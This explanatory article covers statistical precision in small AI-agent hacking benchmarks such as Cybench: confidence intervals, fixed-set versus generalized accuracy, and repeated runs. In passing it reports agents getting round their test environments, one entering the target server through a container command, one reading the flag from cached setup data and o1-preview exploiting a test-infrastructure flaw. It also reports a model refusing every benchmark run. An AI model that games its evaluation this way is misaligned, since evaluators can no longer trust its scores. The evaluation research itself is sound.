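# Statistical Power and Task Differences in Small Security Benchmarks for AI Agents

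## What do small security benchmarks for AI agents measure, and why are they small?

A security benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of hacking problems with automatic scoring. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers use these benchmarks to measure how much of an attacker's work agents can do without human help. Companies weigh the results when they decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Many benchmarks have only about ten to a few dozen problems, so luck and the choice of problems can both change a score a lot.

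### Agents, tasks and runs

In this field, an agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that works through a problem in many steps by calling tools, usually a command line. The software around the model, called its scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps the history and enforces a budget of steps, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each problem in a benchmark is a task, which people who study tests call an item. A run is one independent attempt by one agent at one task.

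Most of the tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams of human hackers race to find a secret string, the flag, that the organizers have hidden behind a deliberate weakness. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, describe a task called MOTP. The agent receives the source files of a website that asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. One file reveals the username and password. Another contains a type-checking bug that lets a value of the wrong type pass the check on the codes. The agent's copy of the files holds a dummy flag, and only the live server holds the real one, so the agent has to carry out the attack to get it. A program then scores the submitted string 1 if it matches the real flag and 0 if it doesn't.

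A multi-step attack range is a simulated network of several machines in which the agent must chain exploits together to reach a set goal, such as stealing particular data. "The Last Ones", a range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps. Ranges are larger than capture-the-flag tasks, which usually test a single skill in isolation.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. Testers therefore report either pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If every run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a task that an agent solves one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in a single attempt and 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues took the best of three, while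 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% either way. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, gives a pass@k result when it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". That number is relevant to an attacker who loses nothing by retrying, but it gives little information about how reliably the model succeeds.

### Cybench and its scores

Cybench is a good benchmark to study because its makeup is public and its history covers nearly the whole range from failure to perfection. Zhang and colleagues took its 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions:

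| Competition | Tasks | Public release of the challenges | Teams competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | March 2024 | 4,493 |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | October 2022 to August 2023 | 981 |
| GlacierCTF | 9 | November 2023 | 831 |
| HKCert | 2 | February 2023 | more than 500 |

Cryptography is the largest category in Cybench, with 16 tasks. There are 8 tasks in web security, 6 in reverse engineering, 4 in forensics and 4 miscellaneous puzzles. Only 2 tasks cover exploitation in the narrow sense, where the attacker takes control of a program or a machine, so Cybench provides very little basis for scoring that skill separately.

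Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time the fastest human team needed to solve it during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. First-solve time is more objective than the points that organizers assign in advance. It is still a rough measure, because the four competitions drew very different numbers of teams and the researchers had to estimate the times for the two HKCert tasks from announcements in a chat channel.

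In 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of Cybench's 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. The weakest solved 2. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest humans longer than 11 minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all 35 tasks it was tested on in each of ten runs. Anthropic left out the other five because of limits in its infrastructure. Two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 89% and 96%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its strongest models. Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym as the cyber evaluations.

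The rise from 17.5% to 100% is real, but the two scores were measured under different conditions. The 2024 agent had at most 15 steps and remembered only the last three. Anthropic also found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong in earlier tests, and it revised the older scores. Budgets and refusals affect scores just as much. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 Cybench tasks three times each with a limit of $2.10 a run. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86.4%, and would have scored 76.1% with a limit of 80 cents. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 runs before calling any tools. A benchmark score therefore depends on the scaffold, budget and safeguards as well as the model.

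### Why the sets stay small

Building and checking a task takes skilled people. For each Cybench task, the team wrote or adapted a script that solves it, and an automatic process ran the script to verify that the task could be built and solved. The team also read through the agents' runs by hand and found agents succeeding in unintended ways. One agent used a container command to enter the server it was supposed to attack, and another found the flag in cached data left over from the setup. Zhang and colleagues fixed both faults, and they describe a similar case at OpenAI, where o1-preview completed a broken challenge through a flaw in the test infrastructure. The Cybench paper has 27 authors, and its statement of contributions credits individuals with one to eight tasks each. This checking is worthwhile in a small set, where one faulty task out of 40 can shift the score by 2.5 percentage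 points.

Hard tasks are even scarcer. In May 2026, AISI explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its estimates for long tasks relied on only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. It had few expert completion times for those six, and each one would have taken an expert a working day or longer to provide.

The cost of running agents also keeps these benchmarks small. Working with Irregular, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at that limit cost AISI around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, while some of Irregular's harder challenges cost close to $100. At ten runs per task, a 40-task benchmark would cost $4,000 per model at $10 a run and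 $40,000 at $100. The total grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as *ClashBench* (2026) notes for its own tests of agent behavior, and every extra setting or repetition multiplies it. AISI acknowledged that its samples were large enough to show the effect of bigger budgets but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

Running costs are less of a reason than they used to be for keeping benchmarks of easier tasks small. Kassianik and colleagues paid $42.47 for all 117 of GPT-5.5's runs, about 36 cents each. For tasks like Cybench's, the main limit is now probably the supply of good new tasks. For tasks that the strongest models still fail, both running costs and the supply of new tasks limit benchmark size.

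Some security benchmarks are large. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, and in each one the agent receives a general description of a known weakness in an open-source program and has to reproduce it. Documented bugs are plentiful, so a set like this is easier to expand than a collection of handmade puzzles. Anthropic ran each task once, and Mythos Preview scored 83%. InterCode-CTF, which the testers in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used alongside Cybench, has 79 tasks, but they are at high-school level and took their authors an average of three and a half minutes each. A large total can also overstate the number of distinct tasks. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, has 440 tasks, but these are variations on 110 basic ones. The more demanding ExploitBench, which asks agents to write working exploits for known flaws in V8, the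 Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, has only 41 tasks.

### Five statistical terms

Suppose that Cybench's 40 tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, and that testers want to know the agent's success rate over the whole pool. The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance, between the score on the sample and that true rate. It is about 6 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 17.5% on the 40 tasks. Under the same assumption, it is about 1 percentage point for Mythos Preview's score of 83% on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks.

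A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% or more of those intervals would contain the true rate. Seven successes in 40 give an interval from about 7% to 33%. Official reports now show such intervals as error bars, as in the ExploitBench results chart in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST.

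*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70% on old tasks and 50% on new ones. A tester who runs it once on each of 40 old and 40 new tasks, then applies the usual test for a difference between two proportions at the 5% level, will find a significant difference only about 45% of the time.

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design has a good chance of detecting, conventionally 80% (called 80% power). With 40 old tasks and 40 new ones, and a true solve rate of 50% on the new tasks, it is about 30 percentage points, so the agent's true solve rate on the old tasks would have to be about 80%.

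*Item heterogeneity* is the spread in success probability from one task to another. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the other half, so its pass@3 would also be 50%. If it instead had a 50% chance on every task, its pass@3 would be 87.5%. Real benchmarks fall between these cases, often nearer the first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* gives results for eight models on all 40 tasks. Every model scored zero on one reverse-engineering task, while the average score on another was 69%, counting partial credit.

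### Two questions for a small set

A high score on a small security benchmark may partly reflect training contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions. The challenges from all four competitions used in Cybench were public on GitHub by March 2024. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to limit contamination, and nearly half of the tasks came out after December 2023. Even so, they could not determine how much it affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024. The training data of a model trained in 2026 could include any of the tasks, so even a perfect score could come from skill, memory, or both.

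The other question is whether a small set can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that further safeguards or checks apply. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the thresholds that AI companies have published for hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe theirs in words, without benchmark scores. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Someone therefore has to judge whether a percentage score on a few dozen tasks shows that a model meets such a description.

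OpenAI faced both questions in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its model Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second, 20-task set from more recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra did far better on this set than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on these benchmarks and on work by human experts who had tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

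## How precise is a score from a few dozen tasks?

An agent that attempts 40 tasks once each and solves 20 scores 50%. The simplest way to work out how far this could be from the agent's true success rate is to assume that the agent has the same chance θ of solving every task and that the 40 results are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin. A single result, scored 1 or 0, then has a variance of θ(1 − θ). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of tasks solved out of N has a variance of Nθ(1 − θ). Dividing that number by N gives the score, and it divides the variance by N², which leaves θ(1 − θ)/N. The standard error is the square root:

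SE = √(θ(1 − θ) / N)

Testers don't know θ, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 20 out of 40, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. About 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so the textbook 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 15.5 points, or 34.5% to 65.5%.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 50%, the margin is 31 points with 10 tasks, 22 with 20 and 10 with 100. A benchmark would need 385 tasks to reduce it to 5 points.

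### Four intervals for one score

The textbook confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor with few tasks, and worse when the score is close to 0% or 100%. Statisticians have three well-known alternatives.

The *Wilson interval* still uses the normal curve, but its standard error is calculated from each candidate value of θ instead of from the observed score. The interval contains every θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ.

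Statisticians call the *Clopper-Pearson interval* exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower end is the true rate at which an agent would have a 2.5% chance of solving at least as many tasks as it did, and its upper end is the rate at which the agent would have a 2.5% chance of solving at most that many. The interval of 7% to 33% given earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 7 of 40 Cybench tasks, is a Clopper-Pearson interval. The textbook formula would have given 6% to 29%.

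The *Beta-posterior interval* is Bayesian. The tester starts from a uniform prior, which treats every true success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it with the results. After s successes in N tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + N − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. The mean of this distribution equals the success rate the tester would get by adding two imaginary tasks, one solved and one failed.

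| Tasks solved | Textbook normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 34.5% to 65.5% | 35.2% to 64.8% | 33.8% to 66.2% | 35.1% to 64.9% |
| 38 of 40 | 88.2% to 101.8% | 83.5% to 98.6% | 83.1% to 99.4% | 83.5% to 98.5% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 91.4% to 99.9% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters when an agent solves 20 of 40 tasks. At 38 of 40, the normal interval extends past 100%, and its lower end is about 5 points too high. At 40 of 40, θ(1 − θ) is zero at the observed score, so the standard error is also zero. The interval is then the single point 100%, which, taken literally, would mean that the agent never fails.

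An agent with a true success rate of θ solves 40 tasks in a row with probability θ^40, which equals 2.5% when θ is 91.2%. That rate is the lower limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for a perfect score on 40 tasks, so an agent with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of about one task in eleven.

For a perfect record, the Beta-posterior interval excludes 100%, the value that the record supports best, because it cuts 2.5% off each end of the distribution. A tester can avoid this by taking the most probable 95% of the distribution instead, which gives 93.0% to 100%.

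### How often the intervals contain the true rate

A method's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which its interval contains the true rate. With 40 tasks, coverage can be calculated exactly for any given true rate. If the true rate is 95%, the agent has a 12.9% chance of a perfect score, in which case the normal interval shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true rate. The normal interval also misses on the rare very low scores, so its coverage is 87%, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval. Even at a true rate of 50%, where the bell curve fits best, the normal interval's coverage is only 92%.

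Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, tested the methods over the whole range of true rates. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to their target coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these, and consider Clopper-Pearson safe but wider than necessary.

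They also tested the bootstrap, a popular method that draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. It did about as badly as the normal interval. Resampling 40 successes can only produce 40 successes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width at a perfect score. In practice, on a 15-question mathematics competition and a 20-question test of tool use, some models' error bars had zero width and others extended past the possible range.

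Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They don't name a minimum size because it depends on the case and is hard for testers to know in advance. They see no reason to risk using the approximation, since the better methods take one line of code and do no worse on large samples. This seems right for security benchmarks, where the strongest agents often score near 100% and the weakest near zero.

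Later work gives figures for the sizes that matter here. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a software package called evalstats and the simulations behind its default settings. For pass-or-fail results, Arawjo used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of an end. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was as follows:

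| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Beta posterior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

Clopper-Pearson coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's. The normal interval does better when true rates are less extreme. When Arawjo drew small samples from the results of real benchmarks, the normal interval covered the full-benchmark score 84.9% of the time with 15 items and 90.7% with 30, still well short of 95%.

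Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score, largely in agreement with Bowyer and colleagues. The two studies disagree about how to compare two models on the same questions. Arawjo found that an older non-Bayesian method had better worst-case coverage for this comparison than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, and ran much faster.

Arawjo's package also does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cutoff is partly a matter of judgment, but it would rule out most category scores on a small security benchmark. Of Cybench's six categories, only cryptography, with 16 tasks, would pass. Exploitation has two tasks, and an agent that solved both would have a Clopper-Pearson interval of 16% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about large benchmarks, where the sample size for a category score is still the number of tasks in that category.

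### What the score is an estimate of

All these intervals are for a "true rate", which can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), formally distinguishes them. The first is an agent's expected score on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, which the paper calls benchmark accuracy, though fixed-set accuracy is a clearer name. The second is generalized accuracy, the expected score over all the potential tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

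People who publish scores often don't say which of these they mean. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes the aim of benchmarking a language model as finding out how well it should perform on similar tasks, which is generalized accuracy. A company that reruns the same 40 tasks after each software update to check that nothing has broken needs only fixed-set accuracy.

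The difference in precision follows from a model with two stages, such as the one in *Beyond the Singular* (2025). Each task i has its own probability p_i that the agent solves it in one run. These probabilities come from an unknown distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each run of task i then succeeds with probability p_i. Fixed-set accuracy is the average of the p_i over the tasks in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is μ. The variance of one run on a randomly chosen task splits into two parts:

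μ(1 − μ) = average of p(1 − p) + σ²

The average of p(1 − p) is the within-task variance, which arises because an agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. The term σ² is the between-task variance, which arises because tasks differ in difficulty. Only within-task variance causes error in an estimate of fixed-set accuracy, since a repeat of the test would use the same tasks. Both cause error in an estimate of generalized accuracy, since another draw of tasks could have been easier or harder. Generalized accuracy therefore has the wider interval unless every task is equally hard for the agent.

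The gap can be large. Three agents that each average 50% on 40 tasks, with one run per task, show the range:

| The agent's chance of solving each task | Margin for fixed-set accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | ±15.5 points | ±15.5 points |
| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | ±9.3 points | ±15.5 points |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0 | ±15.5 points |

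The ordinary binomial margin of 15.5 points is therefore correct for generalized accuracy even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the tasks are drawn at random. For fixed-set accuracy it is usually too wide. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study by Keller and colleagues, confirms both points with results from a test of graduate-level science questions. However, a tester with only one run per task can't get a narrower margin than the binomial one, because a single success or failure doesn't show how consistent the agent is on that task. The tester needs repeated runs of each task to separate the two kinds of variance.

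Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts on Cybench, ten on each of 35 tasks. If its average success rate on those tasks were below 99.0%, it would have had less than a 2.5% chance of a perfect record, so the lower limit for its fixed-set accuracy is 99.0%. The lower limit for its generalized accuracy is 90.0%, because ten runs of one task don't count as ten different tasks, so the sample is only 35 tasks. Hundreds more runs on the same tasks would bring the first limit closer to 100% but wouldn't raise the second, because even a model that never fails on these tasks might fail on one similar task in ten.

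The same gap affects comparisons. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed set without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. One agent could therefore outperform another on the benchmark without proof that it is better at hacking tasks in general.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark addressed this issue in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a critique of the statistics used in studies of language. Suppose that researchers want to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs. They time a group of volunteers on 20 nouns and 20 verbs and find that the volunteers recognize the nouns faster. The standard analysis at the time treated the volunteers as a random sample of people but treated the words as fixed, as if those 40 were the only words of interest. A significant result then showed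 that new volunteers would probably also recognize these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It didn't justify the conclusion the researchers wanted about nouns and verbs in general, because they might simply have picked some easy nouns.

Clark's remedy was a test that treats both the people and the words as samples. Researchers calculate F1, which treats only the people as a sample, and F2, which treats only the words as a sample. They then combine them into a stricter statistic, min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2), which is always smaller than either. If F1 and F2 are both 8, min F′ is 4.

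The error that Clark described can be serious. In the simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), ignoring the variation between words or between people could, in extreme cases, multiply false positives by at least ten. The remedy, min F′, is very conservative when words differ little. Raaijmakers et al. (1999) argued in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique had transformed the statistics used in psychology, but that many researchers misunderstood both the problem and the solution.

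In a security benchmark, tasks correspond to the words in Clark's example, and repeated runs correspond to the volunteers. Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times on each of 40 tasks and calculates a standard error from all 4,000 results. Like a researcher who tests a very large group of volunteers on the same words, the tester has precisely measured performance on those 40 tasks, but would be wrong to present the result as a precise measurement of hacking ability.

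### Are hand-picked tasks a sample of anything?

A good objection to applying this reasoning to security is that random sampling requires a population and a way to draw from it by chance, and benchmark builders have neither. Cybench chose its competitions and tasks by judgment, and no list of all hacking tasks exists from which 40 could have been drawn at random. On this view, "similar tasks" has no definite meaning, and an interval for generalized accuracy looks precise but describes a population nobody has defined. It would then be honest to report only the result on these tasks.

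The same objection applies to Clark's words, since psychologists also choose their materials by hand. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) reply that there are too many possible words and sentences for anyone to list, so the materials in an experiment have to be a sample. That is at least as true of ways to build vulnerable software. A useful check is whether anyone cares about these particular tasks. Nobody outside the benchmark cares whether an agent can break MOTP, the login puzzle described earlier. If another team had followed the same procedure and ended up with 40 different challenges, readers would have used the score in the same way. Readers are already generalizing to other tasks, and treating the tasks as fixed leaves the uncertainty in that generalization out of the error bar without reducing it.

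This reply answers only part of the objection. It justifies asking how much the score would change if the same people built another benchmark in the same way. The binomial interval answers that question only roughly, because the tasks weren't selected at random. The interval may be too wide if the builders deliberately include easy and hard tasks in set proportions, since their benchmarks will then vary less than random draws would. If several tasks come from one competition and share its style, the interval may be too narrow.

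The reply doesn't address bias in how tasks are selected. If competition puzzles are easier for agents than the flaws in real systems, adding a thousand more puzzles would make the score more precise, but it would still overstate how well agents do against real systems. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the debate in psychology, correctly notes that restricting the pool from which researchers sample restricts their conclusions to that pool. For Cybench, the pool is roughly the challenges from professional competitions of 2022 to 2024 that this team would have considered suitable, which is much wider than the 40 tasks but narrower than cyberattacks in general.

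An evaluator who treats the tasks as fixed can claim that this agent, with this scaffold and budget, would get a similar score if someone ran the same tasks again, and that it did better than another agent on them. That is enough for some purposes. For example, an agent that breaks into one difficult, well-secured target is a cause for concern even if that target isn't representative of others. But the evaluator can't claim that an agent with a score of 50% solves half of all professional-level challenges.

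An evaluator who treats the tasks as a sample can make that broader claim, but the interval is wider and the claim holds only if new challenges resemble the old ones. The evaluator then has to describe the population in words and defend the resemblance with evidence about how the tasks were chosen, because the interval provides no such evidence. Keller and colleagues let evaluators choose either approach and ask only that they state their choice explicitly. Generalized accuracy is usually the better choice for a small security benchmark, because decisions based on the score concern targets outside the benchmark.

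## How much do repeated runs and related tasks add?

Testers who want a more precise score but have no new tasks can run the agent on the existing ones again. The two-stage model from the previous section, in which the agent solves task i with probability p_i in each run, shows how much this helps.

Suppose the agent attempts each of n tasks T times. Averaging T independent results divides their variance by T, so the agent's average on task i has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/T around p_i. Let σ_w² be the within-task variance and σ_b² the between-task variance (σ² in the previous section). The average on a randomly chosen task then has a total variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/T. The mean score averages n such tasks, which divides the variance by n:

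Var(mean score) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

This variance applies to generalized accuracy. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second. The variance for fixed-set accuracy includes only the second term.

The previous section described an agent that solves half of its 40 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its mean score is 50%. Each p_i lies 0.4 from the mean, so the between-task variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The within-task variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its standard errors, in percentage points, are:

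| Runs per task | Generalized accuracy | Fixed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 6.3 | 0 |

Running each of the 40 tasks ten times instead of once cuts the standard error of fixed-set accuracy by two thirds, but it cuts the standard error of generalized accuracy by less than a fifth. Even with unlimited runs per task, the 95% margin of error for generalized accuracy would be about 12 points. The 400 runs give about as much information about hacking tasks in general as single runs on 59 different tasks would.

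A tester can calculate both standard errors without knowing either variance in advance. For generalized accuracy, the tester averages the runs of each task, takes the standard deviation of the n task averages and divides it by √n. The spread of these averages includes both kinds of variance. Fixed-set accuracy requires at least two runs per task. The tester calculates a(1 − a)/(T − 1) for each task, where a is the task's average, then takes the square root of the sum and divides it by n. Both standard errors are zero for an agent that never fails, so a perfect record requires the exact methods described earlier.

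Treating every run as a separate task, the mistake described earlier, gives the wrong standard error for both kinds of accuracy. With 400 results and a score of 50%, the binomial formula gives √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points. That is too small for generalized accuracy, where the correct figure is 6.5 points, and too large for fixed-set accuracy, where it is 1.5. Miller (2024) also warns against this mistake in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

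Repetition helps more when the agent is less consistent. Miller gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the within-task variance (1/6) is twice the between-task variance (1/12). Running each task twice then reduces the variance for generalized accuracy by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. The most that repetition could remove is two thirds, compared with 36% for the agent in the table.

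### How much do real agents vary?

Some agents' results hardly vary between runs of the same task. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, reports five runs of OpenAI's Astra on each of 50 tasks. Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. These counts imply a between-task variance of about 0.106 and a within-task variance of 0.008. Four additional runs per task lowered the standard error for generalized accuracy from 4.8 points to 4.6.

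Other agents are much less predictable. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen to expose variation between runs. In five runs at each of 32 test points, the agent passed 15 points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *AgentLens* describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points, but here they made up half of the total. An agent is probably least consistent on tasks near the limit of its ability, so repeated runs should add most when a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

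Repeated runs can also add more to one test than to another with the same average score. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions, and a group of language models averaged about 83% on each. The models' results varied less from run to run on word problems about tables than on formal logic questions, but more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore add more on the logic questions.

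The two error bars can be very different, as a recent engineering benchmark shows. In *PhysDesignBench*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 tasks, such as designing optical components for chips, and scored each design between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran three times on every task and averaged 0.316. Resampling only the runs within each task gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326. Resampling the tasks as well gave an interval of 0.230 to 0.400, eight times as wide. The narrow interval should be about a fifth wider, because resampling from only three runs understates their variance. Momeni and colleagues also point out that low variation doesn't mean reliable success. Sonnet 5.5 scored zero on three of the tasks in all three runs, which made its results look very stable.

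### Sixty thousand runs on software tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run noise on a much larger scale. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in open-source software. The study tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. It ran each of the 12 combinations through the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

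Each combination's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, testers need about nine passes per agent to detect a true difference of 2 points between two agents with 80% power, and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points after a single pass, so some of those improvements are probably noise.

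These figures concern fixed-set accuracy, because every pass used the same 500 tasks, and the uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% with the simpler scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between passes. The standard error for its generalized accuracy is 2.1 points after one pass, and more passes could not reduce it below about 1.8. Nine passes can therefore be enough to establish that one agent is 2 points better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better at fixing software in general.

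Cutting a benchmark from 500 tasks to 40 would make the standard deviation of its scores about 3.5 times as large, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. If agents on a 40-task security benchmark were as inconsistent as those in the software study, their scores would have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 6.4 points from pass to pass, with a median of 5.3. The 4.7 points in the 40-task example fall within this range. The smallest difference that nine passes could detect would then be about 7 points, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 110 passes. That is about 4,400 runs per agent, nearly the same as nine passes through 500 tasks, because the precision of fixed-set accuracy depends on the total number of runs.

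Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in the web framework Django. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

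Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most probable next token. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause differences between runs that should in theory be identical, and scores at zero varied about as much as scores at the usual settings. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's average with the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

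Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, for a related reason. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The uncertainty about other questions is as large as before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it, but a tester who sees identical scores in every pass might think the measurement has become precise.

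### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses the balance between the two kinds of variance as a single number:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks. It also equals the correlation between two runs of the same task. For the agent in the 40-task example, it is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. An ICC of 0 means that the agent has the same chance of success on every task, so repeating a task adds as much information as running a new one. An ICC of 1 means that the agent either always solves a given task or never does, so repeating a task adds no information.

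Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose that testers report the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran two models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and the use of tools:

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
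| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on a single benchmark. On FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model setups. Testers can't assume that an ICC measured with one agent will hold for another, even on the same questions.

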